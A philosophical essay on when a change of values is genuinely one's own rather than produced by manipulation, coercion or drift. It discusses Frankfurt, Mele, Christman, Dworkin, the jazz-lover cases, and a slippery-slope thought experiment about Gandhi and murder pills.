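# Manipulation, coercion and selection pressure as reasons to reject a change of values

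## What separates a value of one's own from an imposed one

People's values change for many reasons. A student comes to believe that animals matter morally and stops eating meat. A new parent finds that their ambitions have shifted in ways they could not have predicted. Values also change because somebody manipulates, indoctrinates or dominates people, or because some outlooks spread faster than others whatever their merits. Most people trust values learned from argument or experience and distrust values instilled by a cult, even when the two look the same from the outside. Philosophers have tried to explain what justifies this difference in trust, and their answers appear in debates about autonomy, consent to medical treatment, free will, and what makes anything valuable.

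The question also matters for the *long reflection*, a proposed period in which a secure humanity would work out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps. The resulting values would deserve trust only if they came from reflection rather than from manipulation or a contest for power during that period.

### Values and changes of value

A *value* here is something a person is motivated towards, and believes to be good, for its own sake. Philosophers disagree about whether valuing requires both. Ke Zhang's *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur* surveys the rival accounts. For David Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, while for Michael Smith it is essentially to judge the thing good. Zhang challenges Smith's account with the example of a music lover who judges death metal good but does not value it. She learns in a college class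 that the music has real merit, goes to several concerts, and decides that the headaches are not worth it.

Alfred Mele's "thin" account, on which valuing something means both wanting it and judging it good, is still too broad. In Zhang's example, Peta thinks ice cream sandwiches are delicious, but she wants to eat one only because her friends have bet on it. Her reasons for wanting the sandwich are unrelated to her reasons for thinking it good, and without a bet she would rarely bother to eat one. Requiring that she want the sandwich "for its own sake" excludes her case.

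A *reflective value change* is a change in what someone values that comes from thinking, learning, experience or discussion. Two other changes resemble it. Someone who wants a yellow box for the chocolates inside will lose interest on finding it empty, but they never valued the box for its own sake. Someone who obeys a gunman acts differently for a while, but their values stay the same.

### Idealization

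People often seem, in hindsight, to have been wrong about what to value. Someone might dote on a puppy that is really a simple robot with no experiences, or devote herself to a cause she would drop if she saw that she had only wanted to impress a friend. To make sense of such mistakes, many philosophers define what a person should value using an *idealization*, an imagined improvement of that person, such as giving her full information or more time to think.

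*Idealizing subjectivism* makes this into a general theory. On this view, a thing is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, the person would have certain attitudes towards it, such as desire, endorsement or commitment, after some idealization procedure. The "because" separates the view from realism. A realist could agree that a fully informed person would care about justice, on the grounds that justice is good and a fully informed person would notice. The subjectivist reverses this explanation and says that the idealized person's attitudes make the thing valuable for the actual person. Subjectivists can therefore hold that people make mistakes about what is valuable without positing values that exist independently of what anyone cares about.

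A blow to the head or brainwashing also turns a present self into a later one, and a surgeon who rewired enough of the brain could presumably make anyone love eating bricks. Anyone who defines good values by a process must therefore specify which processes count. In other fields, we can judge a process by its results. For example, the ideal judge of the time is whoever gets the time right. The subjectivist can't do this, because on their view there is no right answer independent of the process. Nor can they simply require that the process leave the person's values unchanged. That would work for a machine whose goal was stored in a readable part of its program, but humans have conflicting desires, habits and judgments, which the process is meant to make coherent.

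A thought experiment about "galaxy Joe" suggests that looking at values may not be enough to tell whether they are corrupted. No human brain could hold anything close to full information, so the idealized version of an ordinary man, Joe, might need a brain the size of a galaxy. Suppose galaxy Joe shows his favourite world to the original Joe. In it, enormously complex patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines that compute something Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says that it is a little like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and concedes that it is probably not conscious. Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe gravely warns him that this would be a terrible mistake.

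Joe knows that he would agree if he went through the procedure himself. But he would also agree after thorough enough brainwashing, so he can't judge from this whether the procedure is sound. Sound reflection by a far greater mind may well lead to conclusions that the original mind cannot follow, and corruption may lead to conclusions that look just as strange. The same problem arises in a more everyday case, that of a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears of this can predict that she would consider egoism a discovery after reading the novel, but she can't tell from this whether it would have helped her see something true or merely changed her values.

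The question is easier in principle for a realist, who thinks there is a fact about whether the patterns of light are worth more than the puppies. But Joe can check that fact only through his own judgment or galaxy Joe's, so he still has to ask how each judgment was formed.

One suggested sign of a bad process is that it would have worked whatever its message. This test can condemn acceptable processes and miss bad ones. An orator who could have convinced his audience of anything does seem a dubious source of values, but people also grow attached to whichever home town they happen to have, and few would disown the attachment for that reason. The test would also miss the egoist novel, if that is brainwashing, since it works only because of what the book contains.

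One proposal is to let the person choose the procedure. If Joe's actual preferences about how to reflect settle the choice, those preferences can't be criticized, and a man who is happy to stare at a hypnotic pattern gets whatever values the pattern gives him. If his idealized preferences settle it, the definition is circular. One could require only *self-ratification*, meaning that the person the procedure produces approves of it, but a competent brainwasher can arrange that. Most reasonable procedures may well agree on a good deal, since few of the people Joe might plausibly become would want to eat bricks. But that agreement doesn't decide between the puppies and the light, and appealing to it assumes that someone has already sorted the reasonable procedures from the rest.

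### Three people who come to love jazz

If the content of a value cannot show whether someone imposed it, we can look at how the person came to hold it. A *disqualifier* is any feature of that process that counts against treating the value as the person's own. The 2023 workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that some changes of value are legitimate and others illegitimate, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate ones nor prevent the legitimate ones. One way to understand "legitimate" is as a description of how the change came about, which leaves open whether the new value is a good one. We use the word in roughly this sense when we call a government legitimate.

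In three invented cases, people come to love jazz by different routes. Jazz bores Daniel, but a friend loves it and he suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he loves it too. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this kind of effort aspiration. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion, psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system, the software that picks what a video platform shows each user, shows clip after clip about the joys of jazz. Within a few weeks Finley is obsessed, reading books on jazz and going to concerts.

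Since there is nothing wrong with loving jazz, whatever bothers people about Elsa's case must lie in how it happened. One proposed criterion considers how far the person determined the process for themselves and how far they kept the ability to slow, stop or redirect the change while it was under way, which is called *course-correction*. Daniel began of his own accord and could have given up on any evening. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, but its methods then exploited her psychology and undermined her control over what followed. Finley falls between them. Finley had no hunch to follow, the company built the system mainly to make money, and such platforms can encourage compulsive watching, but a video feed has less control over people than a cult does. By this criterion legitimacy comes in degrees, which seems right.

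Antidepressants show why self-determination is a better criterion for judging a change of values than whether something physically rearranged the brain. The physical criterion rejects changes caused by an iron bar through the skull or by heroin, as expected, but it also rejects the change in a depressed patient whose medication restores her interest in things, which is absurd. Self-determination allows that change, since she chooses the treatment and can ordinarily stop it with a doctor's help. But freely choosing to start is not sufficient. If the drug unexpectedly brings on schizophrenia in one patient, she chose the pill but not the illness, which may damage the judgment she would need in order to stop.

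A harder case is a pill that makes whoever takes it one per cent more like a mass murderer and comes with a million dollars. Each pill also makes the next one easier to accept. The person always remains able to stop but loses the wish to. The criterion as it stands doesn't handle this case well, because the power to redirect a change is worth little to someone who no longer cares about using it as a result of that change.

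Other changes may be impossible to stop safely midway. Read strictly, the criterion makes every such change illegitimate, even one that the person would endorse both beforehand and after long thought. We could call such a change illegitimate but acceptable because the person's idealized self would approve of it, but then we must again decide which idealization to trust. It seems better to take into account the decision the person makes before the change begins. Someone who understands that she will not be able to turn back, and goes ahead anyway, has exercised a good deal of control over what happens to her, unlike the patient with the unforeseen psychosis, who had no such understanding.

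This reading still rules out pressing a button that would instantly make everyone on earth peaceful, because only the person pressing it would have a say. Defenders of the criterion can accept forgoing some good changes because they fear what people would do to one another without the restriction. It is harder to accept that much of ordinary life falls short of Daniel's standard. People who move into a new social circle tend to absorb its values without deciding to, and often end up holding them sincerely.

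### Three different objections

A friend of Elsa's who is unhappy about her conversion could have any of several complaints, which depend on different facts.

The *ownership objection* is that the value is not really Elsa's, because of how the cult produced it. The objection draws on the ideal of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains this as living by reasons and motives that are one's own and do not come from manipulative or distorting outside forces. The standard example is the philosopher Susan Wolf's Jojo, the son of a brutal dictator, who admires his father and grows up to be just like him. In Zhang's version, Jojo also grows up isolated and indoctrinated. He wants to do evil wholeheartedly, for what he takes to be good reasons, and this desire is a large part of who he is. Zhang nevertheless denies that these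 values are Jojo's own, because he never had the chance to develop the ability to assess them or how he acquired them. If Zhang is right, holding a value deeply is not enough to make it one's own.

The *reliability objection* is that the process that produced a value gives no reason to think the value correct, whether or not it is the person's own. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is, while Harvard-trained ones tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed him to think that he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, considers Ronald Dworkin's reply that someone with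 good reasons for a belief can regard the upbringing that helped them reach it as good luck. Vavova answers that this would let people ignore even the most damning evidence of their own error. A woman who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt it, although the hypnosis has no bearing on where the capital is. Because every belief has some irrelevant influences, Vavova counts one as a problem only when learning of it gives the believer evidence of a mistake.

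Cohen's worry can make sense even if nobody at Oxford mistreated him, but it makes sense only if there is a truth for the process to miss. An idealizing subjectivist can fault Elsa's cult for teaching her falsehoods, but not for failing to track how good jazz really is, because on that theory there is no independent fact about how good jazz is.

The *wrongdoing objection* is that somebody wronged the holder by changing the value in this way. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, arguing with Bob about abortion. She knows some true facts about fetal development that Bob would probably take as grounds for caution. She thinks that would be a mistake, so she deliberately keeps them from him. Everything she does tell him is accurate, and she sincerely believes her conclusion. Breakey argues that she still wrongs Bob, because he has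 not consented to an argument on those terms, she treats him as someone who cannot weigh evidence for himself, and the tactic would fail if he knew about it. Bob has a grievance even if Anna's judgment is good, in which case her tactic may make him more likely to be right. Jurors, by contrast, know that the rules keep certain evidence from them, so a lawyer who stays silent about it does not manipulate them in this sense.

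It also matters how much of a person the influence affects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes ordinary manipulation, such as guilt trips and emotional blackmail, from the "global" kind found in debates about free will, in which someone reprograms all or most of a victim's mind. A guilt trip can wrong a person while leaving her values overwhelmingly her own, but after global reprogramming it is hard to say which values, if any, are still hers. Finley's case is awkward partly because it fits neither description well. Whether anyone wronged Finley depends on what the company knew about its recommender system and meant it to do. Whether the new love of jazz is Finley's own depends instead on how much the videos weakened Finley's ability to stop and think about it, which could be the same whatever the company intended.

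## Whether a value's history matters if its holder endorses it

Elsa loves jazz wholeheartedly because the cult converted her. If a friend offered to undo the conversion, she would refuse, and she might call her conversion the best thing that ever happened to her. Some philosophers think attitudes like hers are enough to make a value a person's own, whatever produced them. Others think a bad enough history can disqualify a value even when its holder fully endorses it.

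### Identifying with a desire

Harry Frankfurt is the best-known defender of the view that history does not matter. His account relies on people's desires about their own desires. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (Talbert 2009) illustrates it with two of Frankfurt's drug addicts. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants it gone. The willing addict would take the drug whatever he thought about it, but he approves of his craving and wants it to move him. For Frankfurt, the willing addict has made the craving his own by *identifying* with it, roughly, by taking its side on reflection. The unwilling addict experiences his craving almost as an outside force. Philosophers call this a *structural* view because only the present arrangement of a person's attitudes counts.

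Frankfurt accepts that a desire can be a person's own even if someone else implanted both the desire and the person's approval of it. He writes that if a person is wholeheartedly behind what he does, "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Mele 2025, *Moral Responsibility*). His only condition is that the person's desires and attitudes fit reasonably well into the rest of his psychology, since otherwise they are not genuinely his.

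There are good reasons to think a value's history doesn't matter if its holder endorses it. Nobody chooses the temperament or the parents they start with, so if people had to reject every value with an unchosen cause, they would have no values left. The view also fits how people usually treat one another. If a colleague loves gardening and is happy to love it, people consider the interest hers without asking how she came to it.

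If a craving counts as the addict's own only when he approves of it, we can ask what makes the approval his own, and approving of the approval only moves the question up a level. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that appealing to higher-level desires can never guarantee that a choice is the person's own, because indoctrination may have produced those desires too. Frankfurt answers that a decisive commitment settles the question at every higher level at once. That may explain why a person can reasonably stop asking, but an implanted commitment can be just as decisive. Anderson (2008), in *Disputing Autonomy*, sorts theories of autonomy by their response to this regress. Frankfurt and Michael Bratman look for an answer in the structure of the will, while Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele look to the process by which a person acquires her attitudes.

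### Ann, Beth and Charles Manson

Mele argues against the structural view with a case about two philosophers. Ann is very productive and developed her devotion to the work herself. Her colleague Beth produces less, and their dean would like her to be more like Ann. He has a team of brainwashers secretly instil Ann's whole hierarchy of values in Beth. On reflection, Beth finds that her new preferences fully support a life of philosophical work, and she embraces it wholeheartedly. She therefore passes Frankfurt's test as easily as Ann does. Yet Mele thinks that Ann governs her own life whereas Beth has only "ersatz self-government", because the dean and the brainwashers took control of the direction of her life.

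Beth's new life is harmless, which makes the case easy to dismiss. In a more disturbing version, the manipulators turn her into a psychological duplicate of Charles Manson, the cult leader whose followers committed a series of murders in 1969. Mele later replaced Manson with an invented killer, Chuck. The young Chuck enjoyed torturing animals but sometimes felt guilty about it. He wanted to be someone who does as he pleases and rejects conventional morality without ambivalence, so he deliberately rid himself of the guilt. Beth has always been a sweet person, but one night psychologists erase her values while she sleeps and implant Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to stalk and kill a neighbour called George.

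Suppose that she does kill him. The argument then runs as follows:

1. After the manipulation, Beth's psychology matches Chuck's in every respect that counts on a structural view.
2. If a structural view is true, people who match in those respects and act in the same way are equally responsible for what they do.
3. Chuck is responsible for his murders.
4. Beth is not responsible for killing George.
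5. So structural views are false, and how someone came to be as they are can affect whether they are responsible for what they do.

Beth and Chuck match by stipulation, and a structural view is the claim that matching people are equally responsible. Anyone who thinks people are ever responsible for anything will find it hard to excuse Chuck. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the judgment about Beth.

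Mele has tried to make that judgment as compelling as possible. Cyr's *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents* quotes a later version at length. Its victim, Sally, was self-centred and somewhat cruel as a teenager but worked hard to become one of the kindest people on earth. Psychologists replace her values with murderous ones overnight. She kills George the next afternoon, and when she falls asleep that night they restore everything they changed.

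Sally's return to kindness by the next morning may influence readers more than it should, because anyone who pictures blaming her is likely to picture blaming the restored Sally, who would be as horrified as anybody. The judgment that she isn't responsible would be better evidence against Frankfurt if people held it just as firmly about Sally on the afternoon of the murder. Not everyone shares that judgment, either. Björnsson, in *Quality of will and radical value reversals*, describes a survey reported by Mele in which more people denied than affirmed that the victim of such a reversal was responsible, but the average answer was a little over 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, not far below the midpoint.

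### Mele's condition

Mele does not think that every implanted value excuses what follows from it. In 2019 he proposed a condition that picks out one kind of history. On this proposal, a person does not freely perform an action, and is not morally responsible for it, if all of the following are true:

1. For years, until manipulators intervened, his values ruled out his acquiring even a desire to do that kind of thing.
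2. He was morally responsible for having those long-standing values.
3. Shortly before he acted, manipulators abruptly overhauled his values, which made the action attractive to him. He had not agreed to this and bore no responsibility for it.
4. The transformation left him in one of two positions. Either he can still intentionally refrain, but only because of implanted values that are radically unlike any he lost, or his new values make him unable to refrain, in roughly the sense in which Martin Luther said that he could do no other.

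The fourth clause is the least intuitive. Suppose Sally could stop herself from killing George, but only out of a fear of prison that the psychologists also gave her. Her old kindness contributes nothing to this ability, so Mele's condition still excuses her. If some of that kindness had survived and she had ignored it, the condition would not apply. The condition also requires that the person did not consent to the change, so it would not excuse a man who hired the same psychologists to make him ruthless enough to murder a rival.

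Mele lists facts that together seem to excuse Sally but gives no principle that unites them. This makes it hard to say whether someone would also be excused if she had been only moderately kind beforehand, or if her manipulators had taken a year to change her values.

Mele's condition also concerns responsibility for actions, so applying it to the ownership of values takes a further step. Someone can own a value without being responsible for having it. A woman's attachment to her home town, for example, may be as much her own as anything about her, though she did nothing to acquire it and nobody would hold her responsible for it. Mele's condition supports a claim about ownership only if we add that Sally is excused *because* the murderous values are not hers. That is a natural explanation, and Mele's original discussion of Ann and Beth was explicitly about autonomy. But someone could instead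 excuse Sally because she never had a fair chance to avoid becoming a murderer, which leaves open whether the values were hers.

Even if we rewrite the condition to cover holding a value instead of performing an action, it does not apply to Finley. Finley had no opinion about jazz, so no long-standing values ruled out loving it, and the change took weeks. The condition does not apply to Elsa either, unless she had spent years as someone who could not have come to love jazz. The cult's influence may still be objectionable, because Mele gives only one set of facts that is enough to excuse someone, and there may be others. If Beth's case works, it refutes the claim that history never matters, but it gives little guidance about most of the histories people actually have.

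### Blaming Beth anyway

Frankfurt himself accepts that Beth is responsible. Talbert defends the same verdict with P. F. Strawson's idea that blame responds to the *quality of will* people show us, meaning their good will, ill will or indifference. On this view, blame depends on how someone weighs other people's interests when she acts, and a victim can judge that without knowing how she came to weigh them that way.

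This account can excuse some victims of manipulation. In the film *The Manchurian Candidate*, brainwashed soldiers carry out their captors' plans without their own desires or values playing any part. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that made him turn on every radio he saw, although he saw nothing good in having it on. If somebody implanted an overwhelming urge to kill that worked like this, the killing would express no judgment about the victim. The same would be true if a brain disease had caused the urge. Beth, by contrast, thinks about killing George, takes her desire as a reason, and decides that his life does not count for enough to stop her.

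Talbert also asks readers to take the victim's side in a case where Beth's implanted zeal for professional success leads her to injure Ann deliberately to slow down Ann's research. If Ann may not blame Beth, she has to treat the injury as she would treat a mauling by a wild animal, even though a calm and reflective person chose to hurt her.

Mele has sometimes said that someone in Beth's position lacks responsibility only "for a time", since it would be odd if she could live for ten years without doing anything that deserved praise or blame. Talbert replies that it is hard to see what could change. Beth is already a sophisticated adult, and any later review of her values will rely on the values the manipulators gave her. Mele's best answer may be that she learns from the results of what she does, as children do, and so gradually gains some control over what she cares about, though what she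 learns will depend partly on the values she already has.

Talbert holds that if Beth's values guide and explain her actions in the normal way, they are hers in the sense that blame requires. This is compatible with the wrongdoing objection, and Talbert agrees that the dean violated Beth's rights and deprived her of a valuable opportunity to shape herself. It also does not fully answer the ownership objection. If doctors could restore the old Beth and the new Beth refused the treatment, the doctors would need to know whether her refusal has the authority that a patient's refusal normally has. The fact that Ann may resent her does not settle that.

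Björnsson takes a middle position. In his example, Billy, a devoted father of three small children, wakes with implanted selfish values and sneaks out to play golf, leaving them alone for the day. Björnsson holds that someone is to blame for something bad when it results, in a normal way, from their will falling short of what morality can demand of them. Billy's new values may reduce what anyone can demand of him that morning. An ordinary selfish father has also usually fallen short many times in becoming so selfish, while Billy has not. So Billy is less to blame than that father, but still somewhat to blame.

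Björnsson explains the stronger feeling, that Billy is not to blame at all, as an effect of attention. We normally say that a house burned down because lightning struck it, but a fire engineer may say that it burned down because it had no lightning rod. An overnight reversal of someone's values is so remarkable that we treat it as the cause of whatever follows, and we start to see Billy's will as only an intermediate step. Björnsson admits that he feels torn about the case. His explanation is plausible, but a defender of Mele could reply that the reversal holds our attention because it is the important fact.

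A structuralist could also reject the premise that Beth and Chuck match. Matheson (2018), in *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, proposes that a person owns a mental state if and only if it belongs to, or is partly grounded in, a coherent set of psychological states. Sally keeps her memories, and her wish to kill George surprises her. Perhaps the wish fits so badly with everything she remembers doing and caring about that it is not yet hers. A structuralist could then share Mele's verdict without appealing to history. But this makes ownership depend on how thorough the manipulators were. If they had also replaced her memories, the murderous values would cohere perfectly, and it seems wrong that erasing more of her could make those values hers.

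Another possibility, which Michael McKenna has suggested on Frankfurt's behalf, is that the two sides have different conceptions of moral responsibility. If so, some of their disagreement about Beth is not about her history.

### The first values a person has

Talbert's remaining objection is about Chuck, who made himself into a cold-blooded killer. Only someone who already found that life attractive would have tried. If Chuck must be responsible for his character before anyone can blame him for acting on it, then we should also ask whether he was responsible for the earlier values that made him choose it, and so on back to values he just found himself with. Talbert thinks that someone who thinks a value's history matters has no principled place to stop asking.

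How serious this regress is depends on what the historical view requires. A *positive* requirement is that a person have a certain kind of past, such as one in which she helped to form her own values, while a *negative* requirement is only that she lack a certain kind of past. Mele's condition is negative, so it does not imply that people must have made themselves, and the regress can end where the manipulation ends.

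Mele tests the difference with *instant agents*, imaginary beings who come into existence fully formed. One of them, Athena, appears by magic with a complete set of beliefs, desires and values, any of which she can shed at will. Under any positive requirement she cannot be responsible for her first action, because she has no past. Mele thinks this verdict is wrong if Athena is possible. He is not sure she is, because on Donald Davidson's theory of the mind a being with no causal history would have no thoughts. So he also imagines *minutelings*, cloned bodies that technicians keep unconscious for years and then supply with the whole psychology of a real adult, including false memories. A minuteling lives for at most a minute and might spend it on a morally serious decision. Mele is agnostic about whether it would be responsible for that decision.

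The best-known positive requirement comes from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argue that people make the psychological mechanisms behind their actions their own by *taking responsibility* for them. This involves coming to see oneself, on the basis of suitable evidence, as an agent whose choices have effects and as a fair target for praise and blame. Mele replies with the case of Phil, a generous man who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief overnight. The next morning Phil helps to build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends, and thinks for once that he deserves some credit. Few people would deny him credit because the belief was implanted. The example is persuasive, though perhaps because the generosity that motivates Phil was his all along. It suggests that an implanted view of oneself matters much less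 than an implanted value.

Like instant agents, real people begin with values they did not choose. If a value could be someone's own only by coming from earlier values of their own, nobody would own any values. Mele considers Mickey, a very nice little boy just reaching the age at which he can be responsible for anything. Manipulators give him the values of a little rascal overnight, and the next day he gleefully does something unkind to a playmate. McKenna holds that the values children start with at this stage are "dumb luck", so how they got them does not affect their responsibility for their first actions. He thinks only the content of the values matters, since some may be so objectionable that they impair moral agency. He accepts that history makes a difference for adults.

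Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame Mickey. The boy had already learned from the consequences of his behaviour and so had some slight control over what he valued. His old values were also very unlike the new ones, and without the manipulators he was unlikely to do anything nasty. This seems right, but Mele's formal condition does not support it. The condition applies only to people who were responsible for their long-standing values, and small children have no such values, so the verdict rests on the details of Mickey's case. The verdict also leaves open how the manipulators' work differs from a decent upbringing, which likewise gives children values they did not choose.

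A negative requirement still looks like the better choice for ownership. It treats people's values as their own unless something in the values' history counts against this, so children can own their ordinary first values. *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) recommends a similar "default-and-challenge" structure for theories of autonomy in general. A theory of this kind must still specify which histories make a challenge succeed.

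### Learning where a value came from

Gerald Dworkin kept Frankfurt's idea of identification and added a requirement of *procedural independence*. In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), he says that a person is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences that motivate her and the process of identification meets certain procedural constraints. Manipulation, deception and withholding relevant information can all violate these constraints. Elsa identifies with her love of jazz because of what the cult did to her, so her identification does not count.

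It is hard to say which influences violate procedural independence. Dworkin, in the *Epilogue* to *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), called this perhaps the most crucial question still open. His rough answer was to distinguish influences that interfere with the rationality of a person's reflection from those that do not. If a person reaches a conclusion under hypnosis, we regard someone else as responsible for it, but not if the person was given true information and reasoned about it. He acknowledged that philosophers still had to make the criteria explicit. Without them, "procedural independence" is mostly a name for the difference that needs explaining. In *Personal Autonomy* (1999), Vice argues that even identification and procedural independence together are not sufficient for autonomy.

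Christman makes autonomy depend on the person's own attitude to how a desire developed. On his original proposal, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), someone is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free of inhibiting influences and self-deception. The problem with this version is that people can hate how they acquired something they are glad to have. Christman's *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993) gives the example of someone who loves being able to play the piano but hates the methods of the crotchety teacher who taught him.

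Christman later changed the question. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he defends a version that asks whether the person would feel alienated from the value itself if she learned how it arose. To be alienated from a value is to experience it as a constraint, almost as an external force, and to want to reject it. Christman imagines a woman who is devoted to revolutionary activity only because of a kidnapping and torture she no longer remembers. If she would disavow the cause on discovering this, her autonomy is in doubt. Someone who thinks his upbringing was too strict, but accepts the person it made him, is still autonomous.

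The test has the advantages of needing no official list of good and bad causes and allowing people to react differently to similar histories. It also asks for less than wholehearted approval, since most people regard some of their traits with irony. But Elsa might learn exactly what the cult did and feel only gratitude. Christman therefore excludes reflection distorted by factors such as drugs that prevent concentration, intimidation that keeps a person from considering alternatives, or an education that leaves little opportunity to question anything. This excludes Elsa's reflection if the cult is still drugging or frightening her.

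The test has more trouble with Beth. If she is told what the dean did, she will weigh the arguments as clearly as Ann could and conclude that he did her a favour. She therefore passes, unless her implanted values count as a distorting factor. But counting them as one assumes that they are not hers, which is what the test was meant to determine. Christman describes distorting factors as those that guarantee a particular result, and Beth's new zeal may well do that. But so does a mother's love for her child, since no discovery about hormones would make her disown that love.

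Christman concedes that a hypothetical reaction can depend on irrelevant accidents, so the same woman might disavow the revolution one day and not the next. Quante objects that Christman never settles how much alienation rules out autonomy. A test that counts only violent rejection misses much of what troubles people about their own motives, but if it also counts milder discomfort, hardly anyone is autonomous about anything.

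As well as approving values that someone has imposed, as with Beth, the test of reflection can reject values that are the person's own. In one of Christman's own examples, from Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, Jude is in love with his cousin Sue but is still married to someone else. Because of his strict Christian upbringing, he tells himself that he feels only a friend's concern for a relative. He is alienated from his love, yet it seems more truly his than his condemnation of it.

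### Endorsing a change before, after and during it

Beth approves of what happened to her because she now has the values it gave her. Self-ratification is too easily produced to count for much, because a manipulator who changes someone's values doesn't have to do anything more to win her approval. A process that makes someone care about jazz above all else also gives her a reason to be glad it happened, since without it she would have missed what she now considers the best thing in life.

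If someone rejects a value after learning how she came to hold it, that is stronger evidence against the value than her endorsement would be in its favor. A revolutionary who rejects her cause on learning about the kidnapping does so despite everything the kidnapping did to make her loyal.

Being able to reverse a change does not solve the problem either. Cyr discusses Mele's character Mabel, who can immediately undo any mental change that manipulators cause, and finds it plausible that she would be responsible for her actions whatever her history. That is reasonable if Mabel examines each change from the standpoint she had before it, but manipulators could take away that standpoint too.

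One could instead require that a person endorse the change beforehand, based on values the process has not yet touched. This test handles the reversal cases well, since Beth never agreed to the dean's plan and the kind Sally would have been appalled by the change made to her. But people often cannot judge in advance what they will come to care about. Before having a child, a parent may have had no interest in becoming someone who spends every evening at home. A man who grew up despising foreigners might refuse any experience that he expected to soften him. And Elsa, once the cult has converted her, would refuse deprogramming as firmly as Beth would have refused the dean's plan. The test would therefore protect whatever values a person already has, including those that someone imposed on her.

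The ownership objection has little force when someone understands a change beforehand, agrees to it on the basis of her own values, and still approves of it afterwards. A depressed patient who chooses medication and is glad of the result meets all three conditions. But many good changes do not, because nobody could have described them in advance to the person who underwent them.

Asking for endorsement at every step means that each small change needs only the approval of the person about to undergo it. Nobody has to foresee the final result or rely on the judgment of someone whom the whole process has already changed. But a series of endorsed steps can still lead to values the person would have rejected at the start. In Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), Gandhi takes a pill that makes him slightly more murderous in exchange for a million dollars, and repeating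 the trade could eventually make him a murderer.

Gandhi would refuse a million dollars to take a pill that turned him into an unstoppable murderer, because he does not want anyone to die. He might accept the same sum for a pill that reduced his reluctance to murder by one per cent, since he would still be a pacifist for all practical purposes and the money could save lives. Suppose that his reluctance starts at 100, that each pill lowers it by one point, and that at every stage he is comfortable with losing up to five further points but no more. He takes five pills and intends to stop at 95. But once he reaches 95, he cares a little less about pacifism and is comfortable with dropping to 90, and at 90 he is comfortable with 85. After twenty rounds he has taken a hundred pills, collected a hundred million dollars, and lost all reluctance to kill.

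No one has deceived or threatened Gandhi, every version of him agreed to the next change, and the final version has no regrets. Yet the original Gandhi would have refused to go from 100 to 0 at any price. Acceptance does not carry over from one step to the next, because each pill changes the person who judges the next one. More careful judgment at each step would not necessarily help. Suppose that ten copies of Gandhi had to think for a thousand years before approving each pill. Copies of the latest version could drift along with him. Copies of the original would stop him at 95, but only because they would still be using the original's judgment.

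A Gandhi who foresaw this could refuse even the first pill, but that seems a waste, since one pill would earn him a million dollars and barely change him. Alexander's remedy is for him to fix a limit in advance and set a penalty for breaking it. He could swear an oath to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. At 95 he will wish he had set the limit at 90, but the friend has not been taking the pills and can hold him to it. In effect, this gives the original Gandhi a veto over the total change as well as over each step.

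Applying such a veto to every change of values would rule out some improvements. A man who despises foreigners might get used to his new neighbours, come to enjoy their company, and after ten years be ashamed of his old opinions. He endorsed each step, but at the outset he would have rejected the whole change, just as Gandhi would. If those facts were enough to disqualify a change, the man's improvement would not count as his own, any more than Gandhi's corruption would.

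The two cases differ in what changes each man's values. One man learns what his neighbours are like, and that bears on whether he was right to despise them. The million dollars gives Gandhi a reason to take the pill, but neither the money nor the pill gives him any reason to think killing matters less.

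## Manipulation, and whether it needs a manipulator

The dean manipulated Beth when he had her brainwashed, and most people would say that a salesman who flatters a customer into buying a car also manipulates her. These cases have so little in common that it is hard to say what makes both manipulation. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, treats it as one of many ways of influencing people, distinct from both coercion and rational persuasion. Coercion, such as a gunman's threat, changes a person's options. Manipulation, in Joseph Raz's phrase, "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Rational persuasion can also change preferences and goals, but it does so by offering reasons the person can assess.

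Not every influence other than coercion and rational persuasion is manipulation. A man who dresses well for a first date isn't threatening anyone, and his clothes are little reason to think well of his character, but few people would call this manipulation.

### Four definitions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that hardly any everyday manipulation bypasses reason, in the sense of changing someone's attitudes without engaging their capacity to assess, endorse or revise them. This is a problem for the natural idea that manipulation works by bypassing reason. Hypnosis and subliminal advertising would be clear examples of bypassing if they worked as well as people imagine. But suppose Irving wants Tonya to change her plans, so he makes her feel guilty about them, exaggerates their drawbacks and hints that her friends will despise her. Tonya can still think about what to do,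 and may think about little else.

Loosening the definition to cover any non-rational influence would make it too broad, because it would then include a graphic picture of a smoker's lungs and asking a bully to imagine how his victim feels. If we exempt these cases because fitting emotions are part of reason, we have to say which emotions are fitting, and that is close to the question we started with.

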